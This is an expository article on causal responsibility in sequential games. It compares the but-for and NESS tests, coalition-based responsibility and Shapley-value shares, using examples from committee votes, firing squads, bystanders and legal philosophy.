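# Causal responsibility in sequential games: counterfactual tests, sufficient sets of decisions, and blame

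## Sequential games, actual causes and responsibility

Causal responsibility in sequential games lies on the border of game theory, philosophy and law. When several people act in turn, some without knowing what the others did, and the result is bad, it concerns which of their decisions caused the result and who, if anyone, is to blame. Examples in the literature include firing squads, committee votes and climate policy.

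The order in which people act can affect who is responsible for an outcome. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) illustrates this with a real procedure from Montana, where in 2014 the attorney of a man serving 100 years for murder petitioned for clemency. A state board could deny the petition or recommend it, and the Governor could grant or refuse clemency only after a recommendation. If the Board recommended clemency and the Governor refused, the Governor could have freed the man, whereas the Board could not have freed him on its own. If the Governor decided first instead, clemency would still require both approvals, but a Governor who refused could point out that the Board could have blocked clemency even if the Governor had granted it. A list of who approved and who did not would leave out this difference.

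### A small game tree

Game theorists model such situations as an extensive-form game, a tree of decision points and chance points that shows who moves when, what each player can do and how each path ends. The tree described here adds an officer and some probabilities to the "load and shoot" example in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2020).

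The tree starts at the officer's decision point, where the officer either hands a guard a gun from the rack or keeps the rack locked. If the rack stays locked, the path ends and a prisoner lives. If the officer hands over a gun, the path reaches a chance point. Half the guns on the rack are loaded and half are empty, and chance determines which kind the guard gets. Each of the two branches from the chance point leads to a decision point for the guard, who either fires at the prisoner or holds fire. The tree has five paths, and the prisoner dies only on the one where the guard fires a loaded gun.

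The guard cannot tell a loaded gun from an empty one. The guard's two decision points therefore form a single information set, a group of decision points that the player to move cannot tell apart. The guard has to choose one action for the whole set, so the guard cannot plan to fire only if the gun is empty.

A play is one path through this tree from start to finish. A chance move is a step that no player decides, and game theorists conventionally assign it to an imaginary player called nature. A decision is an information set together with the action taken there, and the record of a play is the set of all decisions on it. The record of the fatal play contains two decisions, the officer's to hand over the gun and the guard's to fire. It does not include the bullet being in the chamber, because no player decided that.

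A strategy is a player's full plan, with an action for each of the player's information sets, including those that play never reaches. The guard has one information set and so two strategies. A guard who could check the chamber would have two information sets and four strategies. Strategies often can't be observed. If the officer keeps the rack locked, the guard may have fully intended to fire, but the record will never show it. Shi makes the same point about Montana, where only the Governor knows what the Governor would have done with a recommendation once the Board has denied a petition.

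Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, give the exact definition. An extensive-form game with *n* players consists of:

- a finite tree, whose points other than the ends fall into sets P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ, where P₀ belongs to nature and Pᵢ to player *i*;
- for each of these points, a finite set of actions, one for every branch that leaves it;
- for each point in P₀, a probability for every branch;
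- a division of each Pᵢ into information sets, with the same actions available at every point of a set (otherwise the choice on offer would give the player's position away);
- for each end of the tree, a label, E or ¬E, according to whether the undesired event has occurred.

An end labelled E is a bad outcome, and any other end is acceptable. Ordinary game theory uses payoffs instead of these labels. For example, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) includes a hiring game in which a firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker and loses 2 if it hires a lazy one. Analysts need such numbers to work out what rational players will do. Heitzig and Hiller leave them out because they want to judge responsibility rather than predict behaviour, and for that it is enough to know which ends are bad. They also distinguish chance moves whose odds the players know, as the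 guard does here, from those where the players know only the possibilities and nobody can rightly attach a probability to any of them.

A coalition is any set of players. Heitzig and Hiller add no further requirement, so its members need not be able to communicate. Baier and colleagues also let a coalition pool what its members know. In their example, two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and a mismatch is the bad outcome. Neither player can guarantee a match alone, but the two can as a coalition, because whoever chooses second then knows the first player's choice.

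### Moves made out of sight

A game tree puts one move after another, so it cannot directly show two people acting at the same instant. Heitzig and Hiller consider this a minor limitation, because time is continuous and one of two real actions will almost certainly come first. Two moves count as simultaneous if the later mover cannot know what the earlier mover did, and the tree shows this by putting the later mover's decision points into one information set. By that standard, postal votes that arrive over a fortnight are simultaneous, but two gunshots a second apart may not be.

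The order in which the tree shows the players is arbitrary for moves of this kind, so a sound verdict should not depend on it. Baier and colleagues criticize a definition that Vahid Yazdanpanah and colleagues proposed in 2019 because its verdicts do depend on this order. After a mismatch in the coin game, that definition holds the second player in the tree responsible but not the first, although both had the same two options and neither knew more than the other.

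### Causes, tendencies and blame

A game tree shows everything that could have happened, but it doesn't identify what caused the outcome. Hammond and colleagues observe that models of games usually leave causal ideas implicit. To make them explicit, one first has to specify which kind of causal claim is being made.

Philosophers distinguish actual causation (also called "token" or "singular" causation) from general causation. In two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), "the drought caused the famine" is a claim of actual causation, since it is about one drought and one famine, while "drowsy driving causes crashes" is a general claim about drowsy driving. A general claim can be true even when the corresponding claim about a particular play is false. Handing out guns may well get prisoners killed, but on a play where the gun was empty,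 handing it over killed nobody. Questions of responsibility after the fact concern actual causation, because they are about which decisions in one completed play brought about its bad outcome.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing can be an actual cause. Many say events, but then omissions are hard to classify. If Anna does not water her plant and it dies, it is unclear whether her not watering it is an event. This difficulty hardly arises on a game tree, because the candidate causes are decisions, and Heitzig and Hiller count every form of doing nothing among the available actions. Anglo-American courts, however, often treat omissions differently from acts. As Michael Moore explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they usually impose no liability on someone who merely failed to prevent a harm, unless that person had a special duty or created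 the danger. The game tree does not include this distinction, so anyone who agrees with the courts has to add it.

A person can cause something without being to blame for it. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, complain that lawyers have long used one word for two questions: whether a person's conduct contributed to an injury, which is a question of fact, and whether the law should hold that person to account for it, which is not. In Moore's example, a stabbing victim refuses treatment on religious grounds, knowing that the refusal will kill her. The wound plainly contributed to her death, but whether the attacker must answer for the death as well as the wound is a separate question. The same distinction applies to the officer if a trusted armourer had sworn that every gun on the rack was empty. If the guard then fired and the prisoner died, few people would put much blame on the officer,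 even though the prisoner would have lived had the officer kept the rack locked.

Baier and colleagues make responsibility depend on three conditions. The person must be capable of planning and acting intentionally, their actions must be causally linked to the outcome, and they must have been able to act otherwise. Baier and colleagues set intentions and values aside, so they avoid the word "blameworthiness".

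Responsibility can also be backward or forward. Backward responsibility is for what has happened and goes with accountability and blame, while forward responsibility is for what may yet happen and is close to duty. Heitzig and Hiller have climate change in mind, where people argue about who is to blame for the warming that nobody can now avert and who has to act to limit the rest. In the formal work, backward responsibility concerns a single play that has ended badly, while forward responsibility depends on what could still happen in the tree. Some theories assign backward responsibility even without causation. Heitzig and Hiller hold that a guard who fires an empty gun should bear full backward responsibility, even though the guard has caused no death, because for all the guard knew the gun was loaded.

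Actual causes are hard to identify mostly when more than one act could have brought about the outcome. In overdetermination, the players do more than the outcome requires, so no single act makes the difference. For example, several assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and any one of the bullets would have been fatal. In preemption, one act brings about the outcome before a second act that would have done so can take effect. For example, one assassin shoots a dictator, and a second, who had also taken aim, sees the first pull the trigger and does not shoot.

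The example of the second assassin comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Nearly everyone agrees that the first assassin's shot caused the dictator's death and that the second assassin's taking aim did not, so getting this case wrong counts against a test. There is less agreement about overdetermination. David Lewis, who published the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973, thought such cases unsuitable for testing a theory because people have no clear judgements about them.

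### Three votes for a harmful proposal

Overdetermination can also occur in committee votes. Three members, A, B and C, vote in that order on a harmful proposal that needs two yes votes to pass. All three vote yes, and it passes.

Suppose first that the ballot is secret. The tree has one decision point for A, two for B and four for C, and eight ends. The four ends with at least two yes votes are bad. Since nobody sees anyone else's vote, B's two points form one information set and C's four form another. Each member therefore has just two strategies, yes and no. The three votes count as simultaneous, even if the members vote at different times.

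In an open ballot the tree has the same decision points and the same ends, but B sees A's vote and C sees both. Each decision point is now a separate information set. B has two information sets and so four strategies, while C has four information sets and so sixteen strategies. C could, for example, plan to vote yes if A and B have already carried the proposal and no otherwise. The record of play now also includes what each voter had seen. For example, A votes yes, B votes yes after seeing one yes, and C votes yes after seeing two.

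If any one of the three yes votes were removed from the secret ballot, the other two would still carry the proposal. Each member can therefore truthfully say that it would have passed anyway. But if this excuse holds for all three, then nobody's vote caused the proposal to pass, even though the votes alone determined the result.

In the open ballot, C voted knowing that two yes votes, enough to pass the proposal, were already in. Perhaps that makes C a mere bystander, or perhaps C's vote should be treated like the other two because it had equal weight. A's role is even harder to judge, because B and C would have seen a no from A, and the record does not show how they would then have voted. If B planned to copy A, and C planned to vote yes only after two yes votes, a no from A would have defeated the proposal. If B and C planned to vote yes regardless, the proposal would still have passed,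 yet the recorded votes are the same in both cases.

### Where the tests come from

Courts met this problem well before game theorists did. Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a separate heading for cases in which any two of three or more factors would have sufficed for a harm, as with the three votes, and he reports that the law imposes liability in them. This conflicts with the but-for test, which is the dominant definition of a factual cause in both criminal law and tort law (the law of private wrongs, such as injuries to other people). Under that test, an act is a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it. Wright and Puppe argue that the test works only where there is no overdetermination.

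The main rival, the NESS test, grew out of the same body of law. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Richard Wright developed it from 1985, building on *Causation in the Law* (1959) by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Wright and Puppe trace the underlying idea to John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843).

Between 2009 and 2012, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees applied the NESS test to one-shot games, in which each player chooses once, without reacting to the others. This format fits a secret ballot well, but it leaves out how voters in an open ballot can see and react to earlier votes.

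Most of the work on full game trees dates from 2020 onwards. In July 2020 Heitzig and Hiller sketched a NESS test for decisions at information sets in an appendix, but they preferred to measure responsibility by how much a choice raises the probability of the bad outcome. A year later Baier and colleagues published a version of the but-for test for trees that holds the other players' strategies fixed. In December 2023 Shi published a definition based on a player's power to guarantee an outcome.

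## Counterfactual dependence with the other players' plans held fixed

On a game tree, the but-for test is an exact procedure. Starting from a play that ended badly, we change one player's action, hold the other players' strategies and the results of the chance moves fixed, and follow the tree to its new end. If at least one alternative action leads to an acceptable outcome, the player's actual decision was a but-for cause of the bad outcome.

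Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why the test appeals to lawyers. The law punishes people more for causing a harm than for trying to cause it, so it ought to matter whether the harm would have happened anyway.

The test works well when every act was needed. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares two forest fires. In both, an arsonist drops a lit match and lightning strikes a tree. If the fire needed both, the match and the lightning are each but-for causes. If either alone would have been enough, neither is a but-for cause.

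The secret ballot has the same problem, so no vote counts as a cause under the test. Had C voted no, the yes votes of A and B would each have been a but-for cause. A faction can therefore ensure that nobody is responsible under this test by securing one more vote than it needs.

### Coalitions that could have avoided the outcome

No member of the committee could have stopped the proposal alone, but any two could have. Baier, Funke and Majumdar build their group version of the test on this fact and call it causal backward responsibility. Given everyone's strategies and a bad play that results from them, a coalition is responsible if it meets two conditions:

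- Its members had another joint strategy that would have led only to acceptable outcomes, with all outsiders keeping their strategies and the chance moves on the original play turning out as they did.
- No smaller part of the coalition had such a strategy.

A coalition of one that meets these conditions is a player who passes the but-for test. In the secret ballot, the responsible coalitions are the three pairs: A and B, A and C, and B and C. All three members together could also have defeated the proposal, but they fail the second condition, which excludes unnecessary members, because two of them would have been enough. Halpern, whose definition has a similar clause, remarks that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

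The definition does not depend on what the players knew. After a mismatch in the coin game, either player could have produced a match by choosing the other side, so each is individually responsible, although neither could have known which side to choose. Baier and colleagues describe the coalition as guessing the outsiders' strategy, and the definition assumes that the guess is correct. They reserve the term strategic backward responsibility for cases where the coalition could also have known how to avoid the outcome.

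Derek Parfit had proposed something similar in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Parfit held that the two harm the victim together, because they are the smallest group whose members could all have acted differently and so spared the victim. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, objects that this does not follow from the ordinary comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The pair of shots does not occur if just one of them is missing, and then the other still kills. The game-theoretic definition avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether the pair had a strategy that would have saved the victim, not on what would have happened without the pair of acts.

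### What the fourth bystander would have done

In a secret ballot a strategy is a vote, so fixing the others' strategies means fixing their votes. When players can see earlier moves, their strategies can make their actions depend on those moves, so fixing the strategies does not necessarily fix the actions. Baier and colleagues show this with a car accident in which three victims each need immediate first aid from a different helper. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each either helps a victim whom nobody is yet helping or does nothing. The outcome is bad if any victim dies. The first bystander helps, the other three do not, and victims die.

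Suppose the second, third and fourth bystanders would not have helped, no matter what the others did. Two more helpers were needed, so the responsible coalitions are the three pairs among these bystanders, much as in the committee vote.

Now suppose instead that the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third is then responsible alone, because with the third's help the fourth would have followed, and with the first already helping that makes three. The second could not have saved everyone alone, since the third would still have done nothing and the fourth would have had no example to follow. Nor could the fourth. But the second and fourth could have done it together, so they form the only other responsible coalition. (Parfit's "smallest group", taken literally, would be the third bystander alone, and would leave these two out.)

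The moves are the same in both cases, with one person helping and three not helping. These moves don't determine whether the third bystander could have saved the victims, because if the third helps, the fourth reaches a decision point that the actual play never reached. The answer depends on what we assume the fourth would do there.

*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) looks for the states of a software system that are responsible for an error, holding fixed only the moves actually made. For states off the actual path, it assumes either that all choices help to avoid the error or that all choices outside the coalition work against it. Neither assumption suits the bystanders. If all choices off the path help, the first bystander shares the responsibility despite being the only one who helped, because had the first done nothing,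 the other three would all have been at new decision points, where by assumption they help. The fourth would have no responsibility. If choices outside the coalition work against it, the result is the three pairs again, even if the fourth was in fact ready to follow the third.

A player's plan can also make someone else responsible for what that player did. In another of Baier and colleagues' examples, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that is already loaded. Guard 1 loads, guard 2 holds fire and guard 3 shoots. If guard 3 would have shot in any case, only guard 3 is responsible. But guard 3 might be a junior who wanted to impress the others by finishing the job, and who would have held fire had guard 1 not loaded. Guard 1 could then also have prevented the death alone, and is responsible too.

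The same reasoning applies to the open ballot once the players' plans are known. Suppose B planned to copy A, and C planned to vote yes only after two yes votes. Then A and B are each responsible alone, because a no from A would have led both B and C to vote no, and a no from B would have led C to vote no. C could not have changed the result and belongs to no responsible coalition. If B and C would instead have voted yes regardless, each pair of voters is again a responsible coalition and C belongs to two of them, so voting last, with the result already decided, does not by itself excuse C.

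Baier and colleagues concede that fixing strategies may seem far-fetched, but reply that many stories already specify the players' strategies. The bystander story does so only because it includes what the fourth bystander would have done, which somebody would have to find out at a real accident.

### From coalitions to individual shares

The coalitions alone do not determine how responsible each person is. To divide responsibility among individuals, Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Baier, Funke and colleagues explain in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) that its original purpose was to divide a jointly earned surplus fairly among several producers.

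The calculation imagines the players joining a group one at a time. At some point the group comes to contain a responsible coalition, and the player who has just joined made the difference. A player's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which that player makes the difference. In symbols, let g(S) be 1 if the set of players S contains a responsible coalition and 0 if it does not. With *n* players,

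share of *i* = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of g(Bᵢ ∪ {*i*}) − g(Bᵢ),

where Bᵢ is the set of players who come before *i* in the order.

The first bystander never makes the difference and gets zero, so only the order of the other three matters. If none of them would have helped in any case, any two are enough, and the second to join always makes the difference. Each of the three is second in two of the six orders, so each gets a share of 1/3.

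If the fourth would have followed the third, a group is sufficient once it contains the third, or both the second and the fourth:

| Order of joining | Who makes the difference |
|---|---|
| second, third, fourth | third |
| second, fourth, third | fourth |
| third, second, fourth | third |
| third, fourth, second | third |
| fourth, second, third | second |
| fourth, third, second | third |

The third bystander makes the difference in four of the six orders and so gets a share of 2/3. The second and fourth get 1/6 each. Baier and colleagues interpret the third bystander's larger share as due to failing to set an example for the fourth.

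The second bystander's share has halved, although nothing about that bystander has changed. This is because the shares always add up to 1 if the players together could have avoided the outcome, so one person's share can rise only if someone else's falls. Baier and colleagues therefore warn against comparing shares across plays or games. The fourth bystander's share has also halved, which gives that bystander a reason to claim afterwards to have been waiting for someone else to go first.

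This division gives each member 1/3 of the responsibility in the secret ballot. In the open ballot where B copies A and C waits for two yes votes, A and B get 1/2 each and C gets none.

### Larger majorities

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the properties that make the Shapley value attractive for dividing responsibility among players. Two of them concern fairness. Efficiency means that the shares add up to exactly the total responsibility, and symmetry means that players who contribute equally get equal shares.

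These two properties, symmetry and efficiency, are enough to correct a figure in the full technical report by Baier and colleagues. In its example, eleven people vote in secret between two candidates, and one candidate loses by four votes to seven. If one of the seven had switched, the candidate would still have lost, five to six. Two switches would have reversed the result, so the responsible coalitions are all the pairs among the seven. The report gives each of the seven a share of 1/4, but those shares add up to 7/4 instead of 1. By symmetry and efficiency, each share must be 1/7. Counting the orders in which the voters can join a coalition gives the same answer, because the second of the seven to join always makes the difference, and each is equally likely to be second. The version published in the conference proceedings omits the example.

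An older measure, which Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004, is not meant to add up to 1. Their degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the person's own choice becomes decisive. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, apply it to a candidate who wins by eleven votes to none. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The two measures compare as follows for voters on the winning side:

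| Result | Switches needed to reverse it | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3–0 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 7–4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| 11–0 | 6 | 1/6 | 1/11 |

The degree of responsibility depends on how close a vote came to being decisive, so it is the same at 2–1 and 6–5. The Shapley share also depends on how many people share the responsibility. A share of one sixth should not reassure a voter in a 6–5 majority, because that vote alone could have changed the result.

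A weakness of the degree is that it depends only on the smallest coalition to which someone belongs, while the Shapley value counts all of their coalitions. Baier and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that one coalition can therefore outweigh hundreds that are only slightly larger when the degree is used.

Mu and Najib extend the Shapley calculation to probabilistic outcomes. Two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4, and one car stopping is enough to prevent the crash. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash if that group keeps to its strategy and everyone else does their best to prevent one. This probability is 1 if both cars keep to their strategies, 0.6 if only the first does, 0.2 if only the second does, and 0.12 if neither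 does.

The first car's refusal to brake therefore adds 0.48 to the risk if it joins first (0.6 − 0.12) and 0.8 if it joins second (1 − 0.2), which averages 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car a share of 0.24, so the car with the better chance of stopping bears more of the responsibility. The shares add up to 0.88, and the other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained even if both cars had braked.

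Here the players in the group keep their plans and the outsiders can change theirs, whereas Baier and colleagues do the opposite. Both approaches give the same shares for the committee and the bystanders. A group that keeps to its plan ensures the bad outcome exactly when the remaining players contain no responsible coalition, so reversing every order of the players turns one calculation into the other.

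### The match with but-for causes

Baier and colleagues also prove that their definition agrees with the but-for test used in structural causal models. Such a model consists of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from other variables and background conditions. A but-for cause is a minimal set of variables such that setting them to some other values, while the remaining variables still follow their equations, would have prevented the effect.

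Baier and colleagues turn a model into a game by making every variable a player. The players move in an order that puts each variable after those it depends on, and each player sees all earlier moves. A player's available actions are the variable's possible values, and its strategy is the variable's equation. Given the background conditions, the strategies produce exactly one play. They prove that a set of variables is a but-for cause in the model if and only if the corresponding coalition is causally backward responsible in the game.

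The best argument for fixing strategies is that a strategy, like an equation in a causal model, determines what would happen in circumstances that never arose. The fourth bystander's equation might be "never help" or "help if the third helps". Both give the same value in the actual case, where the third doesn't help, yet the but-for causes differ, and people who work with causal models don't find that strange.

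Halpern's vocabulary also fits the coalitions. When either the match or the lightning would have burned the forest, Halpern counts the two together as the cause and each as "part of a cause". Similarly, a single yes vote in the secret ballot is part of two causes. Halpern considers this treatment an advantage because it distinguishes a fire that needed both events from one for which either was enough.

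But the theorem covers only but-for causes. Halpern's full definition also includes other causes, mainly to handle preemption, and the two approaches differ on those causes.

### How much computation the test needs

Checking whether a given coalition is responsible takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the tree. The procedure, given in the proof by Baier and colleagues, first deletes every branch that the outsiders' strategies rule out, along with the branches not taken at chance moves on the actual play. It then treats the remaining tree as a contest between the coalition, which wins at every acceptable outcome, and a single opponent. Known methods solve such contests in polynomial time, and the coalition could have avoided the outcome if it can win with certainty. Finally, the procedure repeats the check with each member removed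 in turn, to make sure that no smaller part of the coalition would have been enough.

Individual shares are harder to compute because *n* players form 2ⁿ coalitions. Baier and colleagues show that deciding whether a player has any share is in NP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer can be verified quickly given the right evidence. Here the evidence is a responsible coalition that includes the player. Computing the exact share is in #P, the class of problems that amount to counting such pieces of evidence.

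These results are upper bounds, so the problems could be easier. The 2025 paper proves hardness for its related setting, in which only the actual path is fixed. Under the hostile assumption, deciding whether a state has a positive share is among the hardest problems in NP, and computing the share is among the hardest in #P. Under the friendly assumption, both take polynomial time for the simplest kind of requirement, that the system never enters a forbidden state.

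For a vote, the main computational burden is writing down the tree. The tree for a secret ballot among eleven people has 2,048 ends, and the tree for one among thirty has more than a billion. There are as many coalitions as ends, so checking every coalition takes polynomial time in the size of the tree. This check also takes polynomial time in any other game where every player has a real choice on every path, so the hard cases can only be trees in which some paths end before every player has had a real choice.

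## Necessary elements of sufficient sets, and the test in one-shot games

Under the NESS test, a vote can be a cause even though the proposal would have passed without it. The vote only has to be a necessary element of a sufficient set (hence "NESS").

### From Hume to Wright

The test combines two older definitions. In 1748 David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He then added, as if it were the same thing, that without the first object the second would never have existed. Wright and Puppe point out that the first definition makes a cause sufficient for its effect, while the second makes it necessary. They credit Arthur Schopenhauer and John Stuart Mill with connecting the two by recognizing that what is sufficient for an effect is nearly always a set of conditions, each of which is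 necessary for the set to be sufficient. Schopenhauer also observed that people tend to reserve the word "cause" for the change that completes the set, although strictly the whole set is the cause. In the committee, people following this habit would single out B, who cast the second yes vote.

Hart and Honoré gave lawyers a version of the test in 1959. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie introduced the INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. For example, a match dropped in a forest is insufficient for a fire, because a fire also needs dry wood and oxygen. The match is a necessary part of the set of match, wood and oxygen, which is sufficient. That set is unnecessary, because lightning could also have started a fire.

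Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, treats INUS as another formulation of the intuition behind the NESS test. But the two originally differed on the cases that matter here. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, note that Mackie's 1965 version of INUS included a further condition that ruled out overdetermination, and that he dropped this condition in 1974. Under the 1965 version, none of the three votes in the secret ballot would count as a cause.

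Wright's version became the standard one. Two of its critics, Fumerton and Kress (2001), report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider it an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Wright (2021) says in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics now generally accept the test, as do a growing number of the courts that know of it.

### The test in steps

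To find out whether a condition *c* was a cause of an outcome:

1. List the conditions that actually held.
2. Choose a set of them that includes *c* and was sufficient for the outcome.
3. Take *c* out of the set. If the remaining conditions are not sufficient, *c* was a cause.
4. If they are still sufficient, try another set. *c* was not a cause if every such set remains sufficient without it.

In the secret ballot, the yes votes of A and B are a sufficient set, because two votes carry the proposal however C votes. A's vote alone is not enough, so B's vote is necessary to the set and is therefore a cause. By the same reasoning, A's vote is a cause, and so is C's, which is a necessary element of the pair it forms with A's. The set of all three votes is also sufficient, but no single vote is necessary to it, which is why no vote passes the but-for test.

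The test doesn't make everyone a cause. If C had voted no, the set of all three votes would still be sufficient for the proposal to pass, but it would also be sufficient without C's vote. The same is true of every other sufficient set that includes C's vote, so C would not be a cause.

Many writers also require the sufficient set to be minimal, so that every element is necessary for its sufficiency. Braham and van Hees call this the strong NESS test, and the version in the steps above the weak one. Both tests identify the same causes. If a set is sufficient with *c* and insufficient without it, we can remove superfluous elements one by one until the set is minimal, without ever removing *c*. The difference matters only for measuring how much each person contributed.

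### What counts as sufficient

Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. In his main example, adapted from Wright, Claire poisons a cup of tea, and Pamela drinks it and dies. The poisoning and the drinking seem to be a sufficient set, and the poisoning is necessary to it, so Claire's act is a cause. In a second version of the story, Pamela has barely finished her tea when David kills her with a gun, before the poison can take effect. Only David's shot killed her. But the poisoning and the drinking happened exactly as before, so if they were sufficient in the first case, they seem to be sufficient in this one too.

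Wright had answered in 1985 that poisoned tea causes a death only if the victim is still alive when the poison takes effect. On his account, the sufficient set needs this third condition, and Claire's act was not a cause because the condition did not hold. Halpern replies that the original two conditions are sufficient without it. Once Pamela has drunk the tea, she ends up dead whether or not she is alive when the poison takes effect.

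He adds that if the list of conditions has to grow, it is hard to see where to stop. Some people might be immune to the poison, so perhaps the set should include Pamela's lack of immunity. If an antidote exists, perhaps the set should also include the fact that nobody gave it to her.

Fumerton and Kress describe the same difficulty in terms of two kinds of sufficiency. Conditions are lawfully sufficient if the laws of nature guarantee that the outcome will follow. The poisoned tea is lawfully sufficient for Pamela's death, since nobody who drinks it will be alive the next day. Conditions are causally sufficient only if they actually cause the outcome, which the tea did not. They say Wright was sympathetic to basing the test on causal sufficiency, but warn that this could make the test circular, because a definition of causation would then rely on an understanding of causal sufficiency.

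Wright's later formulation is meant to avoid this circularity. It requires a cause to be part of the complete set of conditions specified by a causal law, all of which must have held. Halpern objects that this defines neither "causal law" nor what makes a law relevant to a case. Wright and Puppe, following Mill, define a causal law as a regularity that people learn from observation and that has no exceptions under any conditions that could actually arise. It must also belong to the smallest and simplest set of regularities that together explain everything that happens. This definition does not use the word "cause", so it is not obviously circular.

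The reply gives the right verdict on Pamela, but only if we add information that the formula "necessary element of a sufficient set" does not contain. "Whoever drinks this poison is dead by the next day" has no exceptions either, and it holds even for people who are shot in the meantime. To exclude it, we have to recognize that it follows from two more basic laws, one about what poison does to a living body and one about what bullets do, which we could learn from a toxicologist.

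Halpern expected that a proper definition of sufficiency would need structural causal models. Beckers (2023) gives such a definition in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. A set of variables with their actual values is sufficient for an effect if the effect occurs no matter what values all the other variables take.

We can apply this definition to Pamela's death using an equation on which she dies if David shoots her, or if Claire has poisoned the tea and Pamela is alive when the poison takes effect. David's shot is sufficient alone, so it is a cause. The poisoning is not sufficient alone, because under the equation it leads to her death only if she is alive when it takes effect. She was not alive then, so we cannot add that condition to make the set sufficient. Claire's act is therefore not a cause, as Wright said in 1985.

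This result depends on a very odd combination, in which nobody shoots Pamela, she is not alive when the poison takes effect, and yet she does not die. It also depends on how the modeller writes the equation. If the modeller leaves out whether Pamela was alive at that point, and writes only that she dies if Claire poisons the tea or David shoots her, the poisoning becomes sufficient and Claire's act is a cause again. So even with an exact definition of sufficiency, the modeller has to know how poison and bullets kill in order to choose the equation.

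### Players' strategies as the elements

In a committee vote, the rules of procedure settle most of this because they specify which combinations of votes carry a proposal. Braham and van Hees use the same advantage in their version of the test for one-shot games, where an outcome function determines the result of every combination of strategies. The elements of a sufficient set are strategies that the players actually chose.

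Let T be a group of players, s_T the strategies its members chose, and π(s_T) the set of all outcomes that remain possible once those strategies are fixed and everyone else is free to do anything. For an outcome of kind A:

- s_T is sufficient for A if every outcome in π(s_T) is of kind A.
- Player *i* made a causal contribution to A if some group T that includes *i* has strategies sufficient for A, and the strategies of T without *i* are not sufficient.

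The main example is a rescue. Three walkers find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Lifting it takes two people, but all three help. Let the group T consist of the first and second walkers. They can lift the trunk whether or not the third walker helps, so their two strategies are sufficient for the rescue. If we remove the second walker from T, only the first walker's lifting remains fixed. The other two might both stand by, and then the jogger would stay trapped. The second walker therefore made a causal contribution, and the same argument applies to the other two.

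Removing a player from the group means leaving that player free to do anything, like everyone else outside the group, rather than supposing that the player did the opposite. Applying the NESS test therefore never requires working out what the third walker would have done if the second had refused, whereas applying the but-for test does.

The definition also implies that anyone who made a causal contribution had an alternative. If player *i* had only one strategy, removing *i* from a group could not add any possible outcomes. The alternative may not have changed the outcome in the actual circumstances, as it would not have for each walker, but it must change the outcome under some combination of the other players' choices.

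The choice of players matters a great deal because not acting is also a strategy. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees 2009, published in a journal in 2012) gives the example of someone who promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so if she were a player in the game, her omission would pass the test just as the promiser's does. Her omission is excluded only because whoever set up the game did not include her as a player. Braham and van Hees accept this, and say that the choice of game already reflects moral expectations and so needs justifying.

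They make a similar point about committees. A member who voted no is not a cause if the game starts with the vote. But if the game starts earlier, when people agree to serve on the committee, and no vote could have taken place without this member, the member may be responsible.

A one-shot game does not solve Pamela's case. When Claire and David are the players and Pamela dies if either acts, each act is sufficient for her death, so both count as causes. Beckers explains that this happens because the outcome function connects strategies directly to the outcome, with no place for intermediate steps such as whether Pamela was alive when the poison took effect.

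### Degrees of causation

Braham and van Hees also want to measure how much each person contributed. They accept that, within any one sufficient set, a condition either is a cause or is not. Suppose a committee's members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, a proposal needs 51, and only the first two members support it. The member with 35 votes is no more of a cause than the member with 20, because the proposal needs both. Differences of degree appear only when we count the sufficient sets to which each person is necessary.

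Let Cᵢ be the collection of sufficient sets of actually chosen strategies to which player *i*'s strategy is necessary. Then

degree of causation of *i* = (number of sets in Cᵢ) / (the sum of these numbers over all players).

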